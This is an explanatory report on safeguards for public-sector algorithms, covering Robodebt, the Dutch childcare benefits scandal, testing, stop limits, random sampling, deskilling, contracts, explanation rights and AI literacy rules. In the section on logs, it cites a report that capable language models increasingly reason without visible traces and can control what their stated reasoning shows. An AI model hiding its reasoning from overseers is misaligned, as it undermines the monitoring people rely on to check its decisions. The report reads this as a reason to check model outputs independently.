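An office can find such a fault before launch by running the system on old cases that experienced staff decided without it. The cases should cover everyone the system will affect, including people with seasonal income, two jobs or an employer listed under different names. Robodebt sometimes failed to match employers' names and counted the same earnings twice. Nobody had tested the screens that recipients had to use, either.

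A small pilot tests assumptions about how people will respond, as well as the software. When the department tried its process on 2,600 recipients in 2015, about 60% did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. Failing to respond led to averaging, so the department could have predicted that most people would get an averaged debt. But a draft brief on the pilot never went to the head of the department. The Commission found that, two years later, she decided that the consultancy PwC should not deliver its nearly finished critical report. An office should therefore set the pass mark before the test and send the results directly to someone outside the project who can block the launch.

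The department's figures also show how a system can seem accurate when it is judged by its own results. The department reported that about 80% of its letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Both sides were counting debts calculated by the disputed method. Only an independent calculation, like the one from 2014, could show how many of those debts were correct.

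A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose a municipality tests a risk model on 10,000 applications that contain no mistakes. The model flags 450 of the 9,000 applications from people with steady work and 200 of the 1,000 from seasonal workers. The false alarm rate is 6.5% overall, but 5% for people with steady work and 20% for seasonal workers.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority mentions the difference in false alarms between groups as one possible measure of fairness, and wants organisations to discuss first what level of risk they accept. If the municipality reduces this difference by flagging seasonal workers only at a higher score, it will wrongly flag fewer of them but miss more real mistakes among them, and it will openly apply a different standard to one group. It may do better to repair the data, for example by giving the model monthly income instead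 of an annual total. The model should then be less likely to mistake a winter with little work for a concealed job.

### Confidence scores, unusual cases and logs

Many systems can attach a confidence score to an output, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. An office can use the score to send doubtful outputs to caseworkers, provided it has checked the score against real outcomes. Of 500 outputs with a stated confidence of 90%, about 450 should be right. If only 350 are, the office is letting through three times as many errors as it expects.

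Even an accurate score may cover only part of the decision. Software like Robodebt's could give a 99% confidence score to its match between a tax record and a person and still calculate the wrong debt. An office therefore also needs fixed rules that take unusual cases out of the automatic process whatever their score. These include cases where income varies sharply between months, an employer's record covers a longer period than the person worked, or two sources contradict each other.

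Robodebt sent letters to addresses that could be years old and treated a lack of reply as grounds for a debt. A safer system would stop when a letter goes unanswered and pass the case to an employee, who would phone the person or get the pay records from the employer. This takes time, so a department that has promised savings may prefer to assume that the person owes the money.

Robodebt had a route for people who needed help, but it depended on a "vulnerability indicator" in their file. For at least some of the time, the scheme offered a review with staff assistance only to people with a current indicator, not to those whose file showed only an earlier one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that indicators should no longer expire automatically and that staff should speak to the person before removing one. When a case goes to an employee, the system should suspend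 deadlines and pass on the documents so that the applicant does not have to start again.

A log lets an office reconstruct a decision later. It should record the data the system used, the version of the rules or model, the output and its confidence score, any change a reviewer made, and the time of each step. If the office finds that version 12 misread seasonal income, it can look up everyone affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to object. Robodebt's online system sometimes deleted details of income that people had already declared, which made errors harder to trace and correct.

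Logs contain personal data, so an office must also decide when to delete them. The Commission found that the Australian department had kept old matched data that its own protocol required it to destroy, and had then used the data to build Robodebt. A log kept for correcting mistakes should have a fixed deletion date and should not be used to start new investigations.

With a language model, the log may also include the model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An office should therefore treat the model's stated reasons as a lead to check against the file, and change one fact at a time to test what affects the output.

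### Limits that halt the process

The circuit breaker that the Dutch authority borrows from financial exchanges needs a measure, a limit, a safe state and someone to decide on the restart. The measure could be the number of refusals per week, the share of letters that go unanswered, the share of cases that rest on an estimate, or the share of decisions that people successfully contest.

The limit has to suit the number of refusals an office normally sends. The earlier limit, a rise of a fifth within a week, suits an office that normally sends 300 a week, because chance will almost never produce a rise of 60. In an office that normally sends 30, chance will produce a rise of six or more in about one week in six, and staff will soon learn to ignore the alarm. The small office could count over two months instead, or set a higher limit and have someone read every refusal.

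An exchange can stop trading, but a benefit office that stops everything leaves people without money. Its safe state should be to continue existing payments, hold back refusals, debts and investigations, and let caseworkers handle urgent new applications. The office may overpay some people for a few days, but it can plan for that cost, and most overpayments are easier to correct than an eviction.

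A limit on growth would have been especially useful in Australia. The department could have been barred from sending more than 1,000 letters until someone had recalculated 20 debts by hand. If the 2014 figure still held, about 19 of the 20 recalculated amounts would have been different. That check would have taken a few days of work, compared with the years it took to undo the scheme.

Automatic limits react only to the measures someone chose, so people also need the power to stop the system for other reasons. The Commission found that the focus on savings and numbers in Robodebt meant that stopping was never an option. The power to stop and restart a system should therefore belong to someone who does not have to deliver the savings. Some Dutch organisations have begun to appoint algorithm officers, who keep an overview of the algorithms in use. The Dutch authority thinks such an officer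 needs a clear mandate from the top of the organisation. That mandate could include the power to halt a system.

### A random sample beside the algorithm

An algorithm that selects people for checks also determines what the office learns. Nobody investigates the people it passes over, so their mistakes never enter the records. If the provider then retrains the algorithm on those records, it will select even more people like those it selected before.

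Suppose 10,000 people receive benefits and 5% of the files in every group contain a mistake. The algorithm wrongly associates irregular income with mistakes. The office checks the 500 people the algorithm selects and, in another round, checks 500 people drawn at random.

| | Seasonal workers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People on benefit | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Files with a mistake | 50 | 450 |
| Selected by the algorithm | 400 | 100 |
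| Mistakes found among them | 20 | 5 |
| Drawn at random | 50 | 450 |
| Mistakes found among them | 2 or 3 | 22 or 23 |

If the office checked only the files the algorithm selected, it would see that 80% of the mistakes it found came from seasonal workers, which would seem to confirm that the algorithm works. The random sample shows that seasonal workers account for only 10% of all mistakes. It also shows that the algorithm is no better than random selection at finding mistakes, since both methods find 25 in 500 files.

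In its summer 2024 review, the Dutch Data Protection Authority recommended including a random sample in fraud detection to monitor discrimination, measure whether the algorithm is efficient, and discover new types of fraud. Algorithm Audit also advised municipalities to combine several selection methods to break feedback loops.

Sampling places a burden on people the office has no reason to suspect. If only 5% of files contain a mistake, 475 of the 500 people drawn will have been investigated even though their files were correct. The office can reduce the burden by starting with the documents it already holds and contacting people only if something is unclear. A sample can also be too small to compare groups. Finding two or three mistakes among 50 seasonal workers gives only a very rough estimate of their true error rate, so the office might draw 250 people at random from each group and weight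 the results afterwards. Even then, it would reliably detect only large differences between groups.

Investigators must also check the random sample in the same way as the files the algorithm selects. If they spend two hours on a flagged file and ten minutes on a random one, they will find more in the flagged files and credit the algorithm for their own effort.

### What happens to people's skill

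An office can switch off a system safely only if its staff can still do the work. The most direct recent evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software was introduced with those done on days without AI in the three months after.

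Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so some other change that winter may explain the decline. The patients examined later were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for such differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so it is unclear how much harm the decline did. The Decoder adds that the study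 covered a single AI system and only very experienced doctors.

The doctors may have searched less attentively, rather than lost skill, once they were used to the software marking suspicious spots. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance. Attention might return faster than lost knowledge, but the study did not follow the doctors for long enough to show this.

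The clinics may still have had good reason to use the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain and the 6-point loss both applied to one clinic, it would find adenomas in more patients than before it adopted the software, provided it used the software in more than about 43% of examinations. The loss matters most when the software fails or when a doctor has to notice something it missed.

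Experts quoted by The Decoder sensibly called for regular practice without AI, but the Polish doctors already had days without AI, and their results fell on those days. Practice probably needs to come with feedback. A benefit office that gives caseworkers some files without the algorithm should also tell them which ones they got wrong and compare their results with a baseline, which it has to measure before the system launches. New staff need particular care, since they may never have learned the work without the software.

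### Rehearsing without the system

Many continuity plans say that staff will take over if the software fails. The benefit agency from the earlier example can test that claim with arithmetic. It receives 10,000 applications a month and employs only eight caseworkers because software grants 7,000 of those applications. If the software fails for half a month, 5,000 applications will arrive in that time. At 20 minutes each, they would take 1,667 hours to process, but the eight caseworkers have only 500 hours between them. They could process 1,500 applications, and the other 3,500 applicants would have to wait.

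To keep up, the agency would need 19 more trained people for those two weeks. It could keep a list of former caseworkers in other departments and refresh their training each year. It could also reduce the workload, for example by paying a provisional amount to applicants with no income and checking their files later. Without such a plan, the Australian department running Robodebt had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency workers when the online process failed, and some staff felt ill-prepared for the distressed people they had to help.

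A rehearsal shows whether the plan works. The agency could hold one twice a year:

1. Choose a day and a batch of new applications, and block access to the software for the team that handles them.
2. Let the team do everything from finding the income data to writing the letter, with the current rules on paper.
3. Record the time per file and every point at which someone got stuck, such as a database that only the software can open.
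4. Have a second caseworker check each decision before it goes out, and afterwards compare the decisions with what the software would have produced.
5. Repair what went wrong, and give the next rehearsal to different people.

The agency should also rehearse for software that keeps running but produces wrong results, which is harder to handle than an outage. In this exercise, a manager announces that all refusals since 1 March may be wrong. The team has to stop new refusals, use the logs to find everyone affected, restore their payments and write to them. The team may discover that nobody on duty has permission to stop the software, or that it still sends queued letters after it has been stopped. The agency should run the exercise on a test copy so that mistakes do not affect real applicants.

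### What the contract must secure

A municipality that buys its software can do most of this only if the provider cooperates, and its bargaining power is greatest before it signs the contract. The Dutch authority expects developers of generative AI to be open with the organisations that use their models, so that those organisations can adjust their purchasing and controls. The Royal Commission went further for government and recommended making business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, but an agency can't publish or test them if its contract denies it access.

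The contract should at least secure the following:

- **Testing:** a separate copy of the system, and the right to let outside experts test it and publish their findings.
- **Changes:** advance notice of every update, including a change of the underlying AI model, with time to repeat the tests and the option of returning to the previous version.
- **Stopping:** the ability to halt the system or any part of it without the provider's permission, and without a financial penalty.
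- **Records:** access to complete logs in a format that other software can read, during the contract and for an agreed period afterwards.
- **Repairs:** deadlines for correcting faults, and help in finding everyone whom a fault affected.
- **Departure:** the agency's data and decision rules in usable form, and continued service while a successor takes over.

The rights to test a system, stop it and leave the contract cost money, and a provider may refuse some of them to protect trade secrets. Experts can then test the system under a duty of confidentiality, which protects the provider's code but leaves the public dependent on the experts' conclusions. That may be good enough for a tool that sorts incoming mail. But if a system helps decide whether someone has an income, a municipality that cannot get all three rights should choose a simpler system that it can control.

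The agency also needs to test whether it can use its right to leave a provider. A provider can hand over 200,000 records that nobody else can read, or go bankrupt before it hands over anything. Once a year, the agency could ask for a full export, load a few hundred cases into another system or a plain spreadsheet, and see whether a caseworker can decide them there. If an essential field is missing, the agency can still ask the provider for it.

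## Telling people, explaining decisions and handling complaints

An office that can test, stop and replace its software still lacks some of the facts it needs. A fruit picker, for example, knows why she earns nothing in January, but she can correct the office only if she finds out that a computer misread her income.

### Learning that an algorithm was used

The fruit picker should find out about the computer's role when she applies and again when she gets the decision. Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people about automated decisions when collecting their data. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A sentence deep in a privacy statement won't help her much. She needs to know what the computer does with her application, for example: "A computer compares your income with tax data and selects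 some applications for an extra check."

*Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the Dutch interior ministry's response to a survey of public agencies, reports that the agencies do not mention in their decisions that a computer first selected the case for a check, though some were working on doing so. The survey was limited, and the ministry warned against generalising from it. Telling people about the selection is one of the five conditions under which the Dutch authority allows such selection without specific legislation.

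The agencies also said that they neither keep nor share the selections. This prevents a risk label from affecting later decisions about someone, but it also means that nobody can tell her afterwards whether a computer selected her, or why. An office could instead keep the selection in her file until the appeal period ends, and block its use for anything else. To check its notices, it could take 50 recent decisions that involved an algorithm and count how many of the letters mention the algorithm.

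### The Dutch algorithm register

Public registers let people look up algorithms before they receive any decision. They are probably more useful to journalists, councillors and campaigners than to applicants, who seldom have a reason to search them. A typical entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes how the health care inspectorate uses a decision tree to help decide which new care providers to look at first. It classes the algorithm as "impactful", and records that it is in use, that the inspectorate did a data protection impact assessment, and when the entry was last changed. Other fields cover the considerations for and against using an algorithm.

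The register held roughly 190 algorithms in November 2023 and has grown quickly since. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* reports that it opened with 109 in December 2022 and reached 291 by mid-February 2024. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45. Maastricht had joined but published none, and Gouda had not joined. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains that smaller organisations often lag on transparency because they have little capacity left for managing the technology.

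Registration is not required by law, but central government bodies register because their ministers promised parliament that they would. In July 2025 the Ministerie van BZK reported that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, among others, wanted a legal duty to register every algorithm used in preparing or making government decisions. The state secretary promised only to consider what role the register could play, and in August he was still looking into an obligation. The AI Act will separately require public bodies to register their use of most high-risk systems in a European database.

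More entries do not necessarily mean better information. The central government's audit service examined 37 entries from ten organisations, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises its findings. The organisations nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but they left the impact assessment field empty in two thirds of the entries and listed almost only advantages under "considerations". Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

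Some algorithms are missing from the register. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering software they had bought, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user was responsible. This matters even more for municipalities, which buy much of their software. Organisations can also leave out details if publishing them would harm criminal investigations. They decide case by case what they can share and keep internal records of the rest, according to a letter from the justice and asylum ministries published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Because the register covers only government, it can't help someone rejected by an employer's or a bank's software.

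Even a perfect register would not show the fruit picker whether an algorithm had handled her application. The register could help her adviser if the letter she receives gives the algorithm's name and its entry in the register.

### The right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

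An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the agency owed CK a fuller explanation. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. CK went back to court, and the judges asked the EU court what a sufficient explanation would contain.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that people may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach a particular result. The court reasoned that people have the right to contest such a decision and cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show the person which of their data the system used. A mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The complexity of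 a system does not excuse an organisation from explaining the result. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. With these she could have checked whether the explanation was true. The EU court gave priority to making the explanation easy to understand. That suits most people, but a short, clear explanation can be false, and the one CK received apparently was. The judgment does require the agency to explain any difference between the score it showed her and the one it used. But she may need a regulator or a court to inspect the system to find out whether that explanation is true.

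She also needed unusual persistence. More than five years passed between the first court decision and the EU ruling. Even then, as the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out, the Austrian court still had to settle the underlying dispute.

### Article 86 and decisions with a reviewer

The ruling concerns automated decisions, so the municipality can argue that it does not apply if the fruit picker's caseworker has real influence on the outcome. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many such cases, because it also applies when a person decides on the basis of an AI system's output.

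| | GDPR, as explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that rely on most kinds of high-risk AI, if the person considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for processing the data, here the credit agency | The deployer, such as the phone company |
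| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| Main gap | Decisions in which a reviewer has real influence | Simple rule-based systems that do not count as AI |

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right, and only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The duties for such systems in fields like benefits start in December 2027, so applicants may not be able to rely on Article 86 before then.

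A caseworker's decision that relies on a simple points system may fall outside both laws. Dutch administrative law fills part of this gap, since public bodies must give reasons for their decisions however they reach them. But those rules weren't written with algorithms in mind, and the Ministerie van BZK thinks they may need changing. In a public consultation, legal scholars proposed that public bodies that use an algorithm should have to explain in plain language which data and rules they applied. The association of Dutch municipalities asked for clear limits instead of open standards that officials and judges have to interpret later. The state secretary suggested putting part of the explanation in the decision and the rest online, to keep letters readable. The ministry promised parliament news of a possible change in the law in October 2026.

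### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose the municipality refuses the fruit picker's application and sends her this letter:

> Based on an automated assessment, you do not qualify for assistance. The system weighed various financial and personal data under the applicable rules. More information is available in our privacy statement.

She can't tell from this what the computer thought she earned, so she can't tell whether it was wrong. The municipality could have written:

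> We refused your application of 3 November because our computer put your income at €1,650 a month. The limit for someone who lives alone is €1,400. A caseworker approved the refusal but had no pay slips from you. The computer took the €19,800 that your employer reported for the past twelve months and divided it by twelve. If you earn €1,400 or less this month, the €1,650 figure is wrong and you meet the income rule. You can send us your latest pay slip or phone the review team on 555 0142. They can change this decision. If you need money for rent or food now, you can ask them for an advance. You can also object in writing until 22 December, free of charge.

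The second letter gives her the figure, its source and the calculation, and she needs all three. A letter saying only that she would have qualified with €250 less income would fit the court's suggestion about different data, but she would probably conclude that she earned too much. She can recognise the actual mistake, the division by twelve, only if the letter mentions it.

Before using such a letter, the office could show it to a few outsiders and ask them what information the computer used, what might be wrong and what they would do next. If they can't answer, the letter needs rewriting. If staff can't write a truthful letter because nobody knows why the model produced its score, the problem lies in the model. The audit service found a similar problem when it examined eight central government organisations, of which only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with the GDPR,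 according to Gemeente.nu. An organisation that can't satisfy its own auditors will find it hard to give applicants a reliable explanation.

### Trade secrets and fraud

Dun & Bradstreet refused to tell CK more because it considered the information a trade secret. Austrian law supported the refusal, since it generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice rejected this blanket rule. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person can see.

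This is a fair compromise in principle, because the agency keeps its formula from competitors and someone independent can check it. But CK must first start a case, and the regulator needs staff who understand scoring models. A deployer can spare people much of this if its contract with the provider gives it the right to explain individual results. An explanation like the one in the second letter would reveal very little, because competitors can't rebuild a scoring model from one woman's income and the rule applied to it.

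Preventing fraud is a better reason for secrecy. If a benefit office announced that it checks everyone who reports savings above €5,000, some people would report €4,900. But this justifies hiding only the rules for selecting whom to check. The rules on who qualifies should be public, because people can't comply with rules they don't know. There is also little reason to hide a factor that people can't easily change or misreport, such as age, and a strong reason to disclose it, because using it may be discriminatory.

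For the remaining factors, the office could tell the fruit picker that it selected her application because her income varied, without giving the exact limit. If telling her before the check would let people hide evidence, it could tell her afterwards. The full selection rules should be available to the regulator and the court. Under the GDPR, a country that wants to restrict people's access further must pass legislation setting out the scope of the restriction and the safeguards against abuse, so an office can't cite fraud whenever an explanation would be inconvenient. The random checks described earlier also help, because people who know the selection rules still can't be sure of avoiding a check.

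### Jason's income

Some people never receive a decision they could ask about. PPC Land recounts a case documented by the Dutch authority, in which a home seeker named Jason was never invited to view homes. He asked for the data held on him and discovered that software had put him in the wrong category during a first automated selection because his income had been miscalculated.

Jason received no refusal letter and had no deadline for objecting, and being passed over looks much like bad luck. In the authority's survey of people in the Netherlands, only 36% thought an algorithm was a probable cause of a similar situation. A housing organisation could prevent such cases by showing home seekers the income and category it has recorded for them, and by telling them when that category excludes them from a type of home.

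Until it does, a data access request is the best tool people have. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to respond, and it must provide the data it has calculated or inferred about a person as well as the data that person supplied. Jason's pay slips might all have been right, so a copy of those alone would have revealed nothing. The Court of Justice confirmed that a credit profile is personal data that people can access, even though the organisation created it. Dutch public bodies have set up a website about the data they use for various kinds of decisions. The Ministerie van BZK is considering letting people look up which of their own data each body has processed, and why. This would make many requests unnecessary.

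The organisation has to correct Jason's income figure at the source, or the next monthly update may bring the error back. It must normally pass the correction on to anyone who received the wrong figure. It should then repeat the decisions that relied on that figure, and look for other home seekers whose income the software calculated in the same way. Lost viewings are harder to make up for, because other people now live in those homes. Giving Jason priority for the next suitable home would be reasonable, though someone else would then have to wait longer.

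Predictions are harder to correct than recorded facts such as income, which are either right or wrong. A risk score of 71 is an estimate about people with similar files. The fruit picker can demand that the data behind her score be corrected, and can argue that the score doesn't fit her, but she can't produce a document proving it should have been 40.

### Reaching a person, and appealing

The right to human intervention has little value if the person who answers the phone can only repeat the decision. The office should give people a direct way to reach someone who can see the whole file, accept new evidence, suspend the consequences and change the outcome. That person should not be the caseworker who approved the refusal, since people are reluctant to find fault with their own work.

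To see where its complaint route fails, an office can follow 100 people who phone about a refusal. Suppose 60 get through, 25 of them speak to someone with the power to change the decision, and 10 receive a new decision within a month. The office then knows that it loses most people before anyone considers their case. If it counted only the complaints it handled on time, it might record ten successes and not notice the people it lost.

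Some complaints concern the algorithm itself, and a caseworker can't settle those alone. Gemeente.nu describes an organisation that assigns responsibilities for each algorithm separately instead of only for the organisation as a whole. This takes more work, but a complaint that an algorithm divides annual income by twelve can then go to whoever is responsible for that algorithm.

If the office still refuses, the fruit picker can appeal. For most decisions by Dutch public bodies, people first file an objection with the body itself, usually within six weeks, and it must reconsider the decision in full. They can then go to an administrative court. CK had no such procedure against the phone company, so she turned to the data protection authority. People can also sue companies in civil court, but few would do that over a €10 contract.

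An appeal works badly when only one side can inspect the calculation behind a decision. Dutch authorities use software called AERIUS to calculate nitrogen pollution. In two cases about AERIUS, in 2017 and 2018, the country's highest administrative court ruled that authorities must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind such software in full, in time and on their own initiative. Judges also need to understand this information. In the consultation, the Council for the Judiciary raised the possibility of a specialised investigating judge for cases involving AI, but wanted research on the idea first.

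A risk selection usually can't be appealed separately from the decision that follows it. If the office selects the fruit picker for a check and grants her application after eight weeks, she has gone without money for that time but has no refusal to contest. A complaint about the delay may be her only option, so the office should accept complaints about selection even when the final decision is favourable.

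### The childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax service wrongly treated large numbers of parents as fraudsters or reclaimed all their childcare benefit because of small mistakes. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch Data Protection Authority has compared the effects with those of Robodebt.

One way parents came under suspicion was through risk selection. From 2013 the tax service used a model that learned from earlier files, gave applications a risk score and sent those with the highest scores to officials for a manual check. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials did not learn why an application had scored highly, so they started out suspicious without knowing what to look for. The Dutch authority later fined the service €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including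 in this model.

Parents did not know about the score, so they could not ask whether their nationality had counted against them or point out that the model had misread their file. Many could not find out which document was missing or what they had supposedly done wrong. Some who eventually obtained their files found page after page blacked out. The tax service also kept a separate list of people it suspected of fraud, without their knowledge.

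Parents could object and go to court, but this rarely helped. Objections could take a very long time, and until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the service's view that parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs lost the entire benefit. A parent who had known her score and proved it wrong might still have lost her case. The service suspected other families because it distrusted their childminding agency, and the model played no part in those cases. Better explanations would have exposed the discrimination sooner and let some parents correct mistakes, but would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule that ruined them.

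The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, reported in 2017 that the service had treated 232 families unfairly, and recommended compensation. The scale became clear only after two more years of work by parents, their lawyer, journalists and members of parliament. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### Complaining alone or together

An individual complaint usually works best when the mistake is in one person's data. Jason needed someone to correct his income, and a national investigation would have taken too long. But a person who sees only her own file can't tell that the computer treats all seasonal workers the same way. She may also get her money back without anyone fixing the rule, as happened to people who won their Robodebt appeals.

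Associations can bring such cases together. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, as 171 French drivers did to start the Uber case. Organisations can sometimes also challenge a whole system. In 2020 a coalition of Dutch civil society groups and a trade union persuaded a court in The Hague to stop SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to detect possible fraud. The judges found that it was not transparent or verifiable enough. Residents would have struggled to bring that case individually, because they did not know whether SyRI had analysed their data. But this route depends on somebody organising and paying for it, so groups without an association, such as scattered seasonal workers, may have no one to act for them.

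Ombudsmen are free to use and can see patterns, as the one in the childcare case did with 232 families, but public bodies may ignore their recommendations. A data protection authority can demand the logs, prohibit the processing and impose a fine. But it has to choose among many cases and may take years. At the end of 2023, the Dutch Data Protection Authority noted that only a few Dutch regulators were receiving complaints about algorithms, possibly because people did not know that organisations were using them. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no body coordinates their work, so some people get no redress.

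An organisation can ask for a ruling on its algorithm before anyone complains. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to assess its plan to remove possible discrimination from its matching algorithm. The Institute ruled that Breeze had to adapt the algorithm so that it introduced people with dark skin or of non-Dutch origin to other users as often as everyone else. A benefit office with doubts about its risk model could do the same, and the model would harm fewer people before the office got an answer than if it waited for a complaint.

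Offices can also learn far more from individual complaints than they usually do. Suppose a faulty income rule affects 300 applicants a month and 5% of them complain. Eight caseworkers would share 15 complaints, or about two each. Each would correct those files and notice nothing unusual, while the other 285 wrong decisions remained in place. If someone recorded every complaint with the algorithm and version involved, 15 similar cases in a month would stand out, and the office could correct the other 285 decisions. This is especially important because, in the survey reported by PPC Land, 39% of people who had experienced an unexplained adverse decision never complained.

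## Training people who work with algorithms

A caseworker who has learned that the benefit office's software divides annual income by twelve could recognise the software's error the first time a seasonal worker complains. A general course on AI would probably not teach her how that software calculates income.

### What each role needs to know

The Dutch Data Protection Authority thinks the knowledge people need depends on their role. Teachers, doctors and other professionals should be able to use an algorithm or judge what it produces. People whose work an algorithm manages should understand how it affects them and what they can do if it harms them. Directors must be able to weigh an algorithm's risks, effects and options for control before they approve its use.

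How much a professional needs to know about an algorithm depends on the harm a mistake could cause. *Aan de slag met AI-geletterdheid*, an early 2025 guide from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compares two jobs at a university. A lecturer who prepares lessons with generative AI should understand how it produces text and know that the text may be wrong or prejudiced. Personnel staff who use an online profiling test to admit students to a prestigious programme need to know more about the risks, because a wrong result can keep an applicant out.

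Algorithms already help manage bus drivers, service technicians and care workers. If software rates a bus driver's punctuality, she should know whether helping a passenger in a wheelchair counts as a delay, and who can correct her rating. Her employer has less reason to teach her this than to teach her to use the software, so a union or works council may be a better teacher. She also needs someone at the company who has the power to change the rating.

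Before a director approves a risk model for benefits, she should be able to explain whom it will wrongly flag, what happens to those people, how many hours of review it requires and who can stop it. She does not have to read code. The municipality could ask her to explain this to the council without the provider in the room, and should postpone the purchase if she can't.

### Article 4 before and after July 2026

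From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". According to the European Commission's *Article 4* page, the duty covered their staff and anyone else who operated or used AI systems on their behalf. It applied to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment in force since July 2026, replaced that wording. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of the other people the earlier wording covered. They still have to consider people's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people they use the system on. Under a new sentence, they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

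| Who has the duty | What they must do | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers | Take measures that support the development of AI literacy | Their staff, and others who operate or use AI for them, such as contractors |
| The European Commission and member states | Support providers and deployers; the Commission must also publish practical examples | Providers and deployers, especially smaller companies |
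| The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states | Adopt recommendations, including common objectives | The Commission and member states |

The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions affected persons, but Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them, so nobody in this table has to teach the fruit picker. Article 4 probably doesn't cover the bus driver either, unless she operates the software for her employer.

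In the amendment's preamble, the European Union argues that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Interviews in the Dutch consultancy PBLQ's *White paper AI-geletterdheid* (2025) partly support this. Staff at nine public bodies said they struggled to work out what "sufficient" meant and how to measure it. Some wondered whether the duty extended to citizens who used a chatbot. They also feared that training would become a box-ticking exercise. An organisation that does not have to bring everyone up to a set level can spend more on training the people whose mistakes do the most harm.

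The November 2025 proposal would have gone further by replacing the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German AI education platform KI-Campus, welcomes the decision to keep a duty and calls the new version pragmatic.

The main argument against the change is that the duty now concerns effort rather than results. A benefit office could show its caseworkers a one-hour video and argue that it had supported their development, even if none of them could recognise a wrong score afterwards. The new wording is also hardly more precise, since "support" is as open to interpretation as "sufficient". The sentence about individuals changes less than it seems to, because the Commission had already made clear in its 2025 guidance that organisations did not have to measure each person's level.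 Regulators lost more through the removal of "sufficient", which gave them a standard to hold organisations to. However, PBLQ expected national supervision to begin in August 2026, days after the amendment took effect, so the stricter duty applied for almost 18 months without enforcement.

A benefit office still has good reasons to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy. From December 2027, Article 26 will separately require trained and competent people to oversee high-risk systems used for benefits. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, also warns in its *AI literacy* guidance that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm. It recommends recording the content and length of each course and who took part. These records would help an office defend itself, but they can't show that anyone learned to catch mistakes.

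### The Dutch authority's four steps

The authority wrote its two guides under the old Article 4, but its plan does not depend on the exact wording. It consists of four steps, which an organisation repeats as its systems change:

1. **Identify.** List the AI systems in use, what they could do to people, who works with them and what those people already know.
2. **Set goals.** Start with the riskiest systems, decide what each role must know and be able to do, and make someone responsible.
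3. **Implement.** Train people, put the subject on the directors' agenda with a budget, and be open about where the organisation uses AI.
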